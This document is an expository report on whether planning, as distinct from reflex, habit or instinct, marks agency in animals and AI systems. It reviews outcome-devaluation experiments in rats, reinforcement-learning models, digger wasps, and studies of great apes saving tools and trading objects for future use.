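# Planning ahead versus reacting as a criterion for agency in animals and AI systems

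## How does planning differ from reacting?

A stimulus that is already present triggers a reaction, whereas planning relies on a representation of an outcome that has not happened yet. A cook who touches a hot pan pulls the hand away before deciding anything. A cook can also protect the hand by putting on an oven glove before reaching for the pan, because they expect to be burned without it.

Planning means choosing present actions by representing and comparing the later states they would lead to. Many writers on animal minds, and more recently on artificial intelligence, take planning as a sign that a system acts rather than merely responds. Whether this is a good criterion depends largely on how broadly planning is defined, because several other kinds of behaviour also prepare for the future and look much like planning from the outside.

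### Six words that do not form a ladder

A reflex is a fast, fixed response to a stimulus, such as a blink when air hits the eye. An instinct is a larger piece of behaviour, such as a spider's web-building, whose form and trigger are largely innate. A habit is a learned response that persists because reward followed it in the past, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. All three are reactive because present stimuli or internal states select the behaviour without any representation of its consequences. In goal-directed control, an animal chooses an action based on the outcome it expects and that outcome's current value to it. In planning, the animal also compares later states. Anticipation is the broadest of these terms and covers any adjustment to a coming event, whether inherited, learned or planned.

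It is tempting to stack these with the reflex at the bottom and planning at the top. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, propose a ladder of roughly this sort. A thermostat sits on the lowest rung, with merely reactive behaviour. Insects might reach "sentient" behaviour, in which a system chooses by the predicted sensory consequences of its actions. Mammals might reach "intentional" behaviour, in which the system starts from a goal that may be many steps away and works backwards to the present. ("Sentient" is a technical term here, defined so that it fits into equations, and it carries no claim about feeling. Even so, others objected when researchers applied the word to nerve cells in a dish that had learned to play the video game Pong.)

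The scheme draws a clear and useful line between systems that model the consequences of their actions and systems that do not. It is less convincing as a ranking, because it puts a thermostat, which learns nothing, at the same level as learning programs that store a value for each action but have no model of consequences. Programs of that kind have learned to play Atari games.

The order of the terms also doesn't match how far ahead a behaviour pays off, which is a poor guide to the kind of process that selects it. Someone who brushes their teeth every night out of habit benefits decades later without thinking about that future. Seed, Clayton and colleagues, in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, mention squirrels that keep foraging when they are full of acorns and hoard the excess for winter. The squirrels may be providing for winter without any plan. A driver who compares two lanes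 for the next ten seconds does have a plan, though it is very short.

### Making the reward worthless

Watching an animal often doesn't reveal whether it is planning or reacting. A rat that presses a lever for food looks the same whether it presses out of habit or because it expects food and wants it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, with Christopher Adams, Bernard Balleine and others, developed the outcome-devaluation test to distinguish the two. The experimenter trains the rat to press the lever for a reward, makes the reward worthless to it somewhere away from the lever, then returns the lever and counts the presses without delivering any reward. Psychologists call this final stage extinction.

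In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the pressed-for food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the pressed-for food was sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats returned to the lever, the experimental group pressed less than the controls.

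The rats received no food in that last stage, so the illness could affect their pressing only through something they had retained from training about which food the lever produced. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed, tasted one, and learned on the spot that pressing now produced a food it disliked, and an ordinary habit would have faded in the same way. The control rats had also learned to avoid a food, and Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were of comparable strength, so a general loss of appetite or malaise does not explain the difference.

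The test covers one of the two criteria that psychologists usually require for goal-directed behaviour. Dolan and Dayan (2013) give both in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*: the behaviour should reflect knowledge of how an action relates to its consequences, and the animal should want the outcome when it chooses. To check the first, an experimenter can make food equally available whether or not the animal presses the lever. An animal that knows what pressing achieves should then press less, because pressing no longer gets it any extra food.

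A milder way to devalue a reward than making the animal ill is to let it fill up on the reward first. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes with a flavoured drink before each test. On one day it was the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another it was a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after the other flavour. Each mouse went through both conditions, so fullness alone cannot explain the drop.

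A selective drop in pressing is good evidence that the animal represents the outcome, but continued pressing is weaker evidence of habit because it can have several causes.

Dolan and Dayan name extended training as the main condition for an action to become a habit, especially when there is a single action, a single reward and a schedule on which food becomes available only after some interval. But this shift is less dependable than textbooks suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many devaluation studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

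Alternatively, the animal may not yet know that the food has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. They call this incentive learning, because the rat has to taste the food again to learn its new value. Robert Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues reconcile the findings by how close the action is to the reward. When thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sucrose, illness directly reduced the second action, but the first declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again. Similarly, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found that thirstier rats pressed more for a sweet solution only if they had already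 drunk it while thirsty.

The devaluation may also have failed, and this seems to have happened often in research on people. In a well-known experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers with three days of training kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten to fullness, while volunteers with one day cut back. Three later studies could not reproduce the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snacks kept some of their value, since a full person may still want some for later. They used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among the 107 participants in the main analysis, the amount of training made no difference, most people behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like pressing was most common where the devaluation had worked least well. They found the same link between weak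 devaluation and habit-like pressing when they reanalysed data from two of the failed replications.

An animal or a person who keeps pressing may have a habit, or may have a goal that the experimenter failed to remove. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* similarly argues that "goal-directed" and "habitual" are operational labels that can be safely applied only after the extinction test is over.

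### Stored values and working things out

The clearest explanation of why devaluing a reward changes one kind of behaviour at once and leaves another unchanged comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how any system can learn from reward which actions to take. Reinforcement learning distinguishes model-based from model-free methods. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes model-based learning as learning a predictive model of what actions lead to and using it to evaluate the options. It describes model-free learning as learning the value of actions directly, from the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

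Suppose an animal can go left to a food worth 10 to it or right to a food worth 6, and after long experience it goes left. Someone then lets it eat its fill of the food on the left, away from the choice point, until that food is worth only 1 to it.

A model-based chooser stores the fact that left leads to the first food separately from what that food is worth. At the next choice, it looks up where each path leads, applies the current values, and goes right because the food there is worth 6 and the food on the left is worth 1. It can do this without ever having gone left and received less than it expected.

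A model-free chooser has stored only the number 10 for left and the number 6 for right. Nothing in the number 10 refers to a food, so a change in the food cannot reach it. The number changes only after a visit, by this rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first visit gives 10 + 0.2 × (1 − 10) = 8.2. The same formula gives the values for later visits.

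| Visits to the left since the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | left |
| 1 | 8.2 | 6 | left |
| 2 | 6.76 | 6 | left |
| 3 | 5.61 | 6 | right |

The animal goes left three times for a food it hardly wants, and then switches. The number of visits before it switches depends on the learning rate, with one visit at 0.5 and twelve at 0.05. No learning rate reduces this number to zero, so the devaluation test measures whether the animal's behavior changes before it has any new experience of the outcome.

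The test needs a control group because extinction alone can change a model-free chooser's behavior. With a reward of 0, the same arithmetic lowers the stored value of left from 10 to 8, 6.4 and then 5.12, so the chooser again turns right after three visits, even if it is still hungry for the first food. Researchers therefore have to compare any decline in pressing during the test with the pressing of animals whose reward kept its value.

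A model-based animal switches at once only if it already knows what the first food is worth on a full stomach, and work on incentive learning suggests that a rat may have to taste the food in that state to find out. A model-free animal with long experience of the same situation could also switch at once, because it could have stored one value for "left when hungry" and a lower one for "left when full of that food". An immediate switch is therefore evidence of a model only when that combination of action and state is new to the animal.

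When rewards lie several steps away, the model-based method searches a tree of possible actions and the states they lead to, adding up the values along each branch. This is planning in the full sense, and the computation it requires grows quickly, since two options at each of ten steps make 1,024 different sequences. Model-free methods avoid the search by using the stored value of the next step in place of all the reward still to come. Dolan and Dayan remark that this substitution sometimes makes the method look forward-looking, although everything in the stored values comes from past experience. Value can spread backwards in this way from a reward to whatever reliably precedes it. This is close to what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, and sceptics about animal planning emphasise it.

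Neither planning nor reacting is better in every situation. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan describe a trade-off between computational simplicity and the flexible use of experience. Seed and colleagues suggest that habits have an advantage in stable surroundings, where repeating what has worked is safe and probably quicker than working out the best action each time.

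People appear to use both planning and reacting. Dolan and Dayan describe a task in which a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. Suppose option A usually leads to stage one, but this time it leads to stage two, where there is a reward. A reactive, or model-free, learner becomes more likely to choose A again because a reward followed it, while a planning, or model-based, learner becomes more likely to choose B, the usual route to stage two. A mixture of the two methods fitted the volunteers' choices best, though individuals differed widely, and a demanding second task made people's choices more model-free.

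### From planning to agency

Passing the devaluation test takes very little foresight, since a rat at a lever need only represent the next outcome and its current value. Seed and colleagues distinguish this from acting for an outcome that will have value only later, when the animal's needs have changed. They treat the question of whether animals can imagine such future needs as open and controversial. They also discuss the honeybee, which fits the usual criteria badly. A lost bee that recognises a landmark can work out the direction and distance to its hive and fly a route it has never flown before, which no conditioned response explains. Yet they doubt that the bee represents its flying as the cause of getting home. They consider that there may be two forms of goal-directed behaviour, one in which the animal represents what its action causes and one in which this stays implicit. It is even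 harder to say whether the bee plans, since it need not compare routes to work one out.

A working definition of agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. Stepping around a patch of ice is an action, but slipping on it is not. Philosophers disagree about harder cases. Some require reasons or intentions for agency, and others require much less. An AI system is called an "AI agent" if it takes a series of actions towards a task, whether or not it has agency in the sense that philosophers dispute.

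Two questions recur in this report: whether agency requires planning, and whether planning is enough for agency. If agency requires planning, then a driver who takes the usual road home out of habit, while thinking of other things, is not acting, which is hard to believe. If planning is enough, then a route-finding program that compares a few roads and picks the shortest is an agent, which many people find just as hard to believe.

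## When is provision for the future only instinct?

A young squirrel stores food for the winter before it has ever lived through one. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, take this as enough to show that instinct drives the hoarding. The squirrel has no memory of a hungry winter that it could use to imagine the next one.

Natural selection can produce provision for the future even in a bacterium. As *E. coli* moves through the digestive tract, it meets the sugar lactose and later another sugar, maltose. It switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches any. Strains that happened to do this multiplied more than strains that did it too early, too late or not at all. The process needs only inherited differences between individuals and a sequence of events that stays the same over many generations, so no individual has to learn the sequence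 or think about it.

Migration can work similarly. According to *Ants Can Anticipate the Following Quantity in an Arithmetic Sequence*, environmental and hormonal changes control seasonal behaviour, which requires no sense of the future. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* gives long-distance migration as an example of behaviour that innate rules for responding to cues may be enough to time, far beyond what the animal currently wants. A bird can leave before the food runs out because its ancestors that left at that point survived.

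The first-winter evidence shows that hoarding does not depend on experience of winter, but it does not rule out that an older squirrel sometimes thinks of winter. Similarly, people eat from birth without knowing that food keeps them alive, and some of them later plan meals as well.

Another way to look for instinct, similar in logic to the devaluation test, is to remove the behaviour's purpose and see whether the behaviour continues. A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest with the underside of her bill. Suddendorf and colleagues describe how she completes the movement even if someone removes the egg halfway through, and how she will also roll in a cube-shaped toy.

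### The wasp that checks her burrow

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually illustrate this kind of rigidity with *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes inside, as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. In the usual version she does this every time the cricket is moved, forty times in one case, and never pulls it straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, told the story this way in 1963 and compared the routine to subroutines in a computer. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

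Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations and found that the wasps' behaviour varied more than the usual account suggests. The forty repeats come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Every wasp he tested in that colony behaved the same way, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps stopped checking after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. Fabre treated these wasps as the exception. George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested an American *Sphex* on three days, and each day she stopped checking after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source, a popular biology book of 1931, mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

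Later tests did not confirm that wasps keep repeating the burrow visit whenever their prey is moved. Gerard Baerends, working with a related wasp that hunts caterpillars, saw up to twenty repeats before the wasp broke off. Walter Teschner saw no more than three or four in another species. In the largest test Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each, to a different spot every time. Twelve wasps repeated the visit until the end of the test, ten stopped repeating it and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

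The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn around, so they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. These wasps have to learn a new movement before they can skip the visit.

So the wasp is poor evidence that insects are automata. Breaking the loop is also poor evidence that a wasp plans, because a response that keeps failing can weaken without any planning.

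The Peckhams' wasp did not stop making the check any sooner on the last day than on the first, which gives little reason to think she had understood the trick. The number of repeats measures persistence, which has several causes in a wasp, as it does in a rat pressing a lever.

Baerends found more telling evidence in how the same wasps ordinarily provision their nests. Each female provisions several nests at once and visits a nest without carrying prey before she stocks it. Baerends replaced burrows with plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found on a single visit determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. Her routine is inherited, but she adjusts it to what she finds and remembers the result.

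### Inherited urges that learning steers

Many animals combine an inherited urge with learning. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, describe learning as a way of tuning inherited behaviour to local conditions that change too fast for evolution to follow. Young scrub jays, for example, hide all kinds of objects well before they begin to retrieve any, so the urge to hide comes first. Experience then affects how they act on it, and adults that have stolen food move their own stores if another bird was watching.

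Learning can also have an inherited bias. Regent honeyeaters easily learn to avoid a place where they have just found food and to return after a long interval, which suits food that takes time to replenish. They do poorly when an experimenter reverses this rule. New Caledonian crows use tools even if they have never seen another bird do so, although there is also evidence that they learn from one another.

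In one experiment, rats stored food in a maze where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared from certain places. They learned to avoid those places when retrieving food, but they kept storing food there. Suddendorf and Corballis infer that the rats had little sense of what would happen to the food. At the least, what the rats had learned about those places did not affect where they stored food.

Flexibility alone does not rule out instinct. A bird may choose where to hide a nut and still have no choice about wanting to hide it. Experimenters therefore test whether animals provide for the future in situations that natural selection could not have prepared them for.

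### Needs that nobody feels yet

In 1985 Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof proposed that only humans can act for a future need they do not feel now, a claim known as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A thirsty animal looks for water, but on this view an animal that has just drunk its fill will not set water aside for when it is thirsty again in the afternoon.

Hoarding seems to refute the hypothesis that animals act only on current needs, because animals store food that they do not need yet. Suddendorf and Corballis accept that the hypothesis is false if it covers all behaviour, and they restrict it to flexible behaviour outside instinct. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test in the wild, because no natural example counts against it until someone has shown that the behaviour is not instinctive.

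Suddendorf and Corballis connect the hypothesis to what they call mental time travel, the ability to mentally relive past events and live through possible future ones. They found no convincing evidence of it in other animals, though Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* reports that Corballis later changed his mind. The psychologist Endel Tulving also thought mental time travel was unique to humans, and in 2005 he proposed a test that could prove him wrong.

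The spoon test takes its name from an Estonian children's story, which *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014) retells. A girl dreams of a party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, her favourite. She gets none because everyone had to bring a spoon and she didn't. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. In the test, a subject must likewise get a tool and keep it for a problem it will meet later in a different place.

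An animal that carries a tool away from where it is useful is not reacting to a problem it can see, so the test excludes the simplest kind of reaction. But the tool may have become attractive through conditioned reinforcement, because it was paired with a reward in the past. The animal could then keep the tool without planning to use it later.

### What each control rules out

To rule out such alternatives, Suddendorf, Corballis and their colleagues developed a set of requirements over several papers. In *El futuro como tarea*, a philosophical study of how animals think about the future, Corda and Zapata (2026) explain what each requirement should exclude.

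Over repeated trials, an animal may learn to choose the right tool by elimination, because the other objects bring it nothing. A single trial rules this out, but the animal may still choose the tool because it earned a reward with it in training.

The requirement is also hard to apply fairly. *A spoon full of studies* points out that researchers give children one trial but have given great apes between 14 and 17. Researchers can tell a child that she is going back to the first room, but an ape on its first trial has no way to know that the tool will be useful again. Failure on that trial is therefore weak evidence that the ape cannot plan, while success on the tenth could come from learning. The review sets out the apes' results trial by trial, so readers can at least look at the early ones separately.

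An animal facing a new problem has no history of reward for solving it and probably no inherited response that fits. Ants, for instance, carry any nestmate that gives off oleic acid out of the nest, dead or alive, but an unfamiliar puzzle should not trigger a routine like that. In tool-use tests, though, the problem cannot be entirely new, because the animal has to know what the tool does, and it usually learns this by earning rewards with it.

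A 2011 test of children did not separate foresight from learned preference. Three- and four-year-olds learned to open a box with a key of a certain shape and got a sticker each time. The experimenter then swapped the key for a broken one and took the children to another room. Fifteen minutes later, they could choose one of four keys to take back to the box. Of the four-year-olds, 65% chose the right one, compared with 29% of the three-year-olds and the 25% expected from guessing. The older children may have foreseen that they would need to open the box, or they may have preferred the shape that had brought them stickers.

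If the subject chooses at a different place and time, out of sight of the apparatus, seeing the apparatus cannot prompt the choice. But the subject may still remember that the apparatus is next door, which is knowledge about the present rather than the future.

A bird that provides only for hunger may have inherited a specialised instinct for storing food. Suddendorf and Corballis would be more impressed by an animal that also provided for thirst or cold, in different places and over different intervals. Such variety is good evidence against a specialised instinct but weak evidence against associative learning, which works with food, water and warmth alike.

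Suddendorf considers the greatest challenge in testing animals to be setting up a future need that differs from the present one, according to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* (Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues, 2024). The experimenter must make sure the animal does not already want the reward when it prepares for it.

### Wanting tomorrow's reward today

The last requirement matters because a subject can pass a spoon test without meeting it. Suddendorf and Corballis point out that apes that saved tools to get grapes later probably wanted grapes throughout the experiment. They would need the tool later, but they already had the desire it served. Similarly, the girl in the story may already want chocolate pudding at bedtime.

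This argument protects the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but it does not show that the apes failed to plan. Someone who packs a lunch while hungry is planning just as much as someone who packs it after breakfast. An ape is planning if it represents a later state in which a tool gets it a grape and takes the tool for that reason, whatever it wants at the moment. An ordinary spoon test bears only on whether an animal plans, not on the separate question of whether it can plan for a need it does not feel.

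Suddendorf and Janie Busby designed the "rooms task" in 2005 to test whether a subject can act on a need it does not currently feel. In room A the subject can drink as much as it wants. It then chooses an object to take to room B, where it gets salty food and nothing to drink. During training it chooses only between toys. In the test, the objects include a drink for the first time, along with other new objects so that the subject does not choose the drink just because it is new. A subject that takes the drink while it is not thirsty seems to be providing for later thirst. A control group that can drink in room B should take it less often.

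The design controls well for present thirst if the subject is not thirsty when it chooses, but that may be hard to guarantee. After salt has made the subject thirsty on several visits to room B, signs that it is about to be moved there might themselves make it want a drink. The control group would not rule this out, because its members never learned to connect room B with thirst. Suddendorf and Corballis wrote in 2007 that nobody had run such tests on animals. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes later experiments on jays as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but notes that critics dispute work of this kind and that some of it has failed to replicate.

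### A stricter definition

Corda and Zapata propose a definition of future-oriented cognition that leaves out mental time travel, because nobody can check whether an animal without language imagines living through a future scene. Thinking about the future also doesn't always involve such a scene. Someone preparing for a holiday in Mexico may work out that they need a new passport, and that they need photographs to get one, without picturing Mexico. The definition requires that the behaviour involve representing a future state and not come from a rigid response or mere association.

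The evidence cited for the association requirement is an experiment by Dickerson and others with children aged three to seven. The children used two machines that gave out stickers, one that took a red token and one that took a blue token. The experimenter removed one machine and said that they would return to the other. The children later chose between the two familiar tokens and a new one. Since both familiar tokens had earned stickers, the children could not identify the useful one by its past value alone. Only 14 of 44 four-year-olds chose the useful token, about as many as would by guessing, compared with 39 of 61 five-year-olds. This casts some doubt on the earlier success of four-year-olds with the keys.

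The requirement about the future addresses a different objection, from Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack. They argue that an animal could pass a spoon test with only a model of the world as it is now. The model might include an apparatus in the next room and the fact that a certain tool works on it. When something changes, the animal updates the model and loses the old version, without representing one time as earlier or later than another. On this account, the animal takes the tool because it is useful for something that exists now, and doesn't need to think of a future time when it will use the tool.

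Corda and Zapata reply that some tasks require the subject to work out an order of events it has not learned. In one, children chose an object to take to two rooms, one with a locked box of marbles and the other with a marble run. Children under five correctly picked the key but did not know which room to visit first, while most five-year-olds did. Corda and Zapata argue that some New Caledonian crows meet both requirements, because they choose the right tool among others that once earned rewards and use tools in sequences they have not practised.

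Their definition is closer to planning than mental time travel is, and experimenters can test it. Using children's ages as a benchmark is riskier, because young children may fail a hard test for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Once Atance and Sommerville accounted for differences in how well children remembered the original event, they found that three- and four-year-olds did equally well on a spoon test.

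It is also unclear whether putting steps in the right order requires any thought about time. Someone who fetches a ladder before changing a light bulb can get the order right by seeing that the ladder makes the bulb reachable. Hoerl and McCormack could say that this person has represented how one step depends on the other, but not their order in time. Planning does not require thought about time, since an agent can plan by comparing the states that different actions would lead to.

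## Do great apes plan ahead?

In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described captive chimpanzees that prepared for what they were about to do, but the reward was always in view. He also suggested a harder test, which *Planning Primates* (Osvath, 2010) describes. A hungry chimpanzee would alternate between a room with boxes and a room with plenty of food out of its reach. If it ever brought a box to the food, it would have prepared for a problem it could not see when it took the box. Most later experiments on planning in great apes roughly follow this design, and the spoon test has the same structure.

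### Keeping a tool for an hour

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call ran an early modern version with bonobos and orangutans, published as *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first taught the apes to get grapes out of a container by pushing a thin plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*, a Plexiglas panel blocked the container, and the pipe lay in the room with a dowel, a plastic dish and a bowl. The ape had five minutes to take what it wanted before the researchers led it to a waiting room and cleared away the rest. An hour later they removed the panel and let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe and brought it back. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* instead reports two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, but in both accounts an ape choosing at random would pick a suitable tool a quarter of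 the time.

Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each. They succeeded seven times on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15. A female orangutan called Dokana scored 15, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. The researchers then tested her and the best bonobo, Kuno, with a 14-hour delay that included a night's sleep. Dokana brought back the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, according to Live Science, and Kuno in 8 of 12, which was better than he had done with a one-hour delay.

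The scores vary so widely that the average is not very informative. Two successes in 16 is no better than guessing, so the study gives no reason to think that every ape can do this. Dokana's score is far too high to come from guessing, and the interesting question is how she got it.

Daniel Povinelli, who ran a research group on the evolution of cognition at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, told Science News that the apes may not have been thinking about the coming task. They had learned to use the pipe and knew nothing about the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, which is consistent with gradually learning that having the pipe led to grapes. Dokana missed only once, so she can't have learned much during the test, but she may have learned to like the pipe during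 training.

In one of two further versions of Mulcahy and Call's experiment, two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice, and they chose their tool while the apparatus was out of view. Mulcahy and Call conclude in the published abstract that the apes did not need to see the apparatus to succeed. Osvath gives a weaker result. The apes took the hook more often than chance would predict, and they returned with more hooks than useless objects, but the second difference was not statistically significant. The apes had to bring the hook back to get the juice, so this is weak evidence that apes can prepare for something out of sight.

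The other version was a control for simple reward learning. Four different apes could choose a tool as before, but there was no apparatus when they came back, and an ape that returned with the hook got the reward just for bringing it. If the apes in the main experiments carried tools only because they had been rewarded for it, these apes should have started carrying them too. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, reports that they did so only 2 times in 16 and that two of the four never tried.

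Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the apes were motivated by the tool's future use. But an ape that never carries the hook is never rewarded for carrying it, so the reward had little chance to reinforce the behavior. Lind also finds the result hard to interpret, because the connection between tool and reward was less clear than in the other tests. It is also unclear whether these apes knew what the hook was for, and if they didn't, they lacked the most obvious reason to pick it up. Osvath describes them as naive about its function, whereas Lind says they had the same training as the others.

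Mulcahy was most impressed when an orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it fitted the slot. This was clever, but the orangutan had the slot in front of it when it reshaped the tool, so the episode is better evidence of skill with tools than of foresight.

A cleaner test keeps the tool the same and changes whether the ape will need it. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) gave chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos access to a baited apparatus for a limited time, so making tools beforehand helped. The apes needed eight tools, one tool or none to get the rewards, depending on the condition. They made tools in advance, mainly when they would need them. If past rewards had just made tool-making attractive, the apes should have made about as many tools in every condition, unless they had learned a separate response to each set-up.

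Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, applied similar reasoning to a single orangutan that had begun, without training, to hang up the tool he used to rake in rewards. He did this mostly when he could expect to need the tool again and rarely when he could not. The interval between uses was short, and a second experiment suggested that the tool's unusual size or weight may have prompted the habit. Still, a liking for the tool would not explain why he rarely hung it up when he had no further use for it.

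### A grape now or soup later

Köhler thought it would be an even greater achievement if an ape could set aside a strong immediate interest merely because it expected a later advantage. Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath included a test of this in their 2008 study of chimpanzees and orangutans. Each ape had one training trial in which it sucked fruit soup out of an apparatus through a straw. Later, out of sight of the room with the apparatus, an experimenter offered the ape a tray with four familiar objects, including the straw, and let it take only one. The ape then had to keep the object for 70 minutes, in a compound it shared with the rest of its group, before the soup became available.

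The apes chose the straw almost every time and usually got the soup. Two of them, the chimpanzee Maria-Magdalena and the orangutan Naong, later took part in another experiment. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) re-examined these two apes' earlier scores. Each had completed the whole sequence, from choosing the straw to drinking the soup, at a rate well above chance.

The Osvaths then put a grape on the tray, which the apes could eat at once. They still chose the straw more often than chance would predict. This could reflect self-control, but an ape that had learned to like the straw better than a grape would make the same choice. To check, the researchers gave apes that had just taken the straw a second tray with another straw and a grape. Every ape took the grape from the second tray on every trial. The researchers reasoned that an ape that liked the straw for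 itself would have found the second one just as attractive, whereas an ape that wanted a straw for the soup needed only one.

The reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, because many things that are valued for themselves, such as umbrellas, are much less appealing to someone who already has one.

In the final test, the tray held one familiar item and three new ones, one of which would work as a straw. The new objects looked very different from one another to a human eye. The apes picked the working tool significantly more often than chance and then used most of the ones they had picked.

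In a 2009 critique, Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues argued that associative learning and immediate desires could explain the Osvaths' results. According to Osvath, they still conceded that the apes' choice of unfamiliar tools would be hard to explain without some foresight. This seems right, since no ape had ever earned a reward with these objects. An ape had to see that a new object would work as a straw, which required some knowledge of how the straw got the soup. The results don't show whether the ape also thought of the soup to come, or whether anything that looked usable as a straw had become worth taking.

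William Roberts and Miranda Feeney also worried that the apes might know what straws are for without anticipating any particular occasion. They proposed serving soup, which needs a straw, at 12:10 and honey, which needs a stick, at 13:20 for several days. At 11:00 on the test day, an ape could choose one tool. If it foresaw that soup came first, it should choose the straw. Osvath, Caroline Raby and Nicola Clayton replied that an ape could pass by knowing the order of the meals without imagining either one. That objection matters much less for planning than for mental time travel, because planning doesn't require a mental picture.

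### Trading with a person

The results are much less clear when the future problem involves dealing with a person rather than using a tool on an object. In 2008 Dufour and Sterck taught chimpanzees to trade a particular object to a human for food. The chimpanzees later had ten minutes in a room with this object and others that they associated with other foods but had never traded. An hour later, in a different room, a person offered to trade.

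The chimpanzees brought the right object and traded it no more often than chance would predict. According to Osvath's account of the follow-up checks, a preference for certain objects may explain why three of the six animals failed, but not the other three. Four of the six picked the correct object when they could trade it immediately. Removing all the other objects from the room made little difference. However, the chimpanzees in the same study succeeded at a tool task with the apparatus out of sight.

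Suddendorf and Corballis cited the failure as evidence that great apes have surprisingly poor foresight. Osvath and Persson point out that the associative explanation also has trouble accounting for it. The researchers had rewarded the chimpanzees many times for handing over that object, so an ape that just collects whatever has brought it food should have taken it. The other objects were also associated with food and might have competed with it, but the chimpanzees did little better when those objects were absent.

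Osvath and Persson repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, where keepers routinely trade food for objects that should not be in the enclosure. The apes had to trade a strip of bent metal that none of them had favoured beforehand. After 5 to 14 training trials, all four traded it correctly five times out of five.

In the tray test, an ape could take one of four objects from a person who had not been involved in the training. Fifteen minutes later, another person in a different place offered a piece of banana in exchange for the strip. In the room test, the four objects lay on the floor for 15 minutes with nobody present, and the ape could take as many as it liked out of the room. The trade again took place 15 minutes later.

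| Ape | Tray test: chose the strip | Tray test: traded it | Room test: took the strip | Room test: traded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manda (chimpanzee) | 9 of 13 | 9 | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Maria-Magdalena (chimpanzee) | refused to take part | – | 7 of 12 | 7 |
| Naong (orangutan) | 12 of 13 | 11 | 7 of the 8 times he entered | 7 |
| Dunja (orangutan) | 11 of 14 | 0 | never entered | 0 |

Naong's results are the most convincing. He failed to bring out the strip only once in the room test, when he accidentally swept it through the mesh, and he tried to get it back before leaving with two other objects. He also did nine of his tray trials after a two-year break, with no new training beyond a short check that he remembered the trade.

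The two chimpanzees' choices changed over the trials, which their averages don't show. Manda chose the strip only once in her first five tray trials and then every time, which looks like learning during the test. Maria-Magdalena took the strip in seven of her first nine room trials and in none of the last three.

Dunja scored zero for a different reason. She usually chose the right object, but each time she then went to the male's enclosure and he took it from her. Osvath and Persson suggest that she may have valued his company more than the reward, a fifth of a banana. Counting only successful trades would make her seem to have no foresight, when she may have had a different goal.

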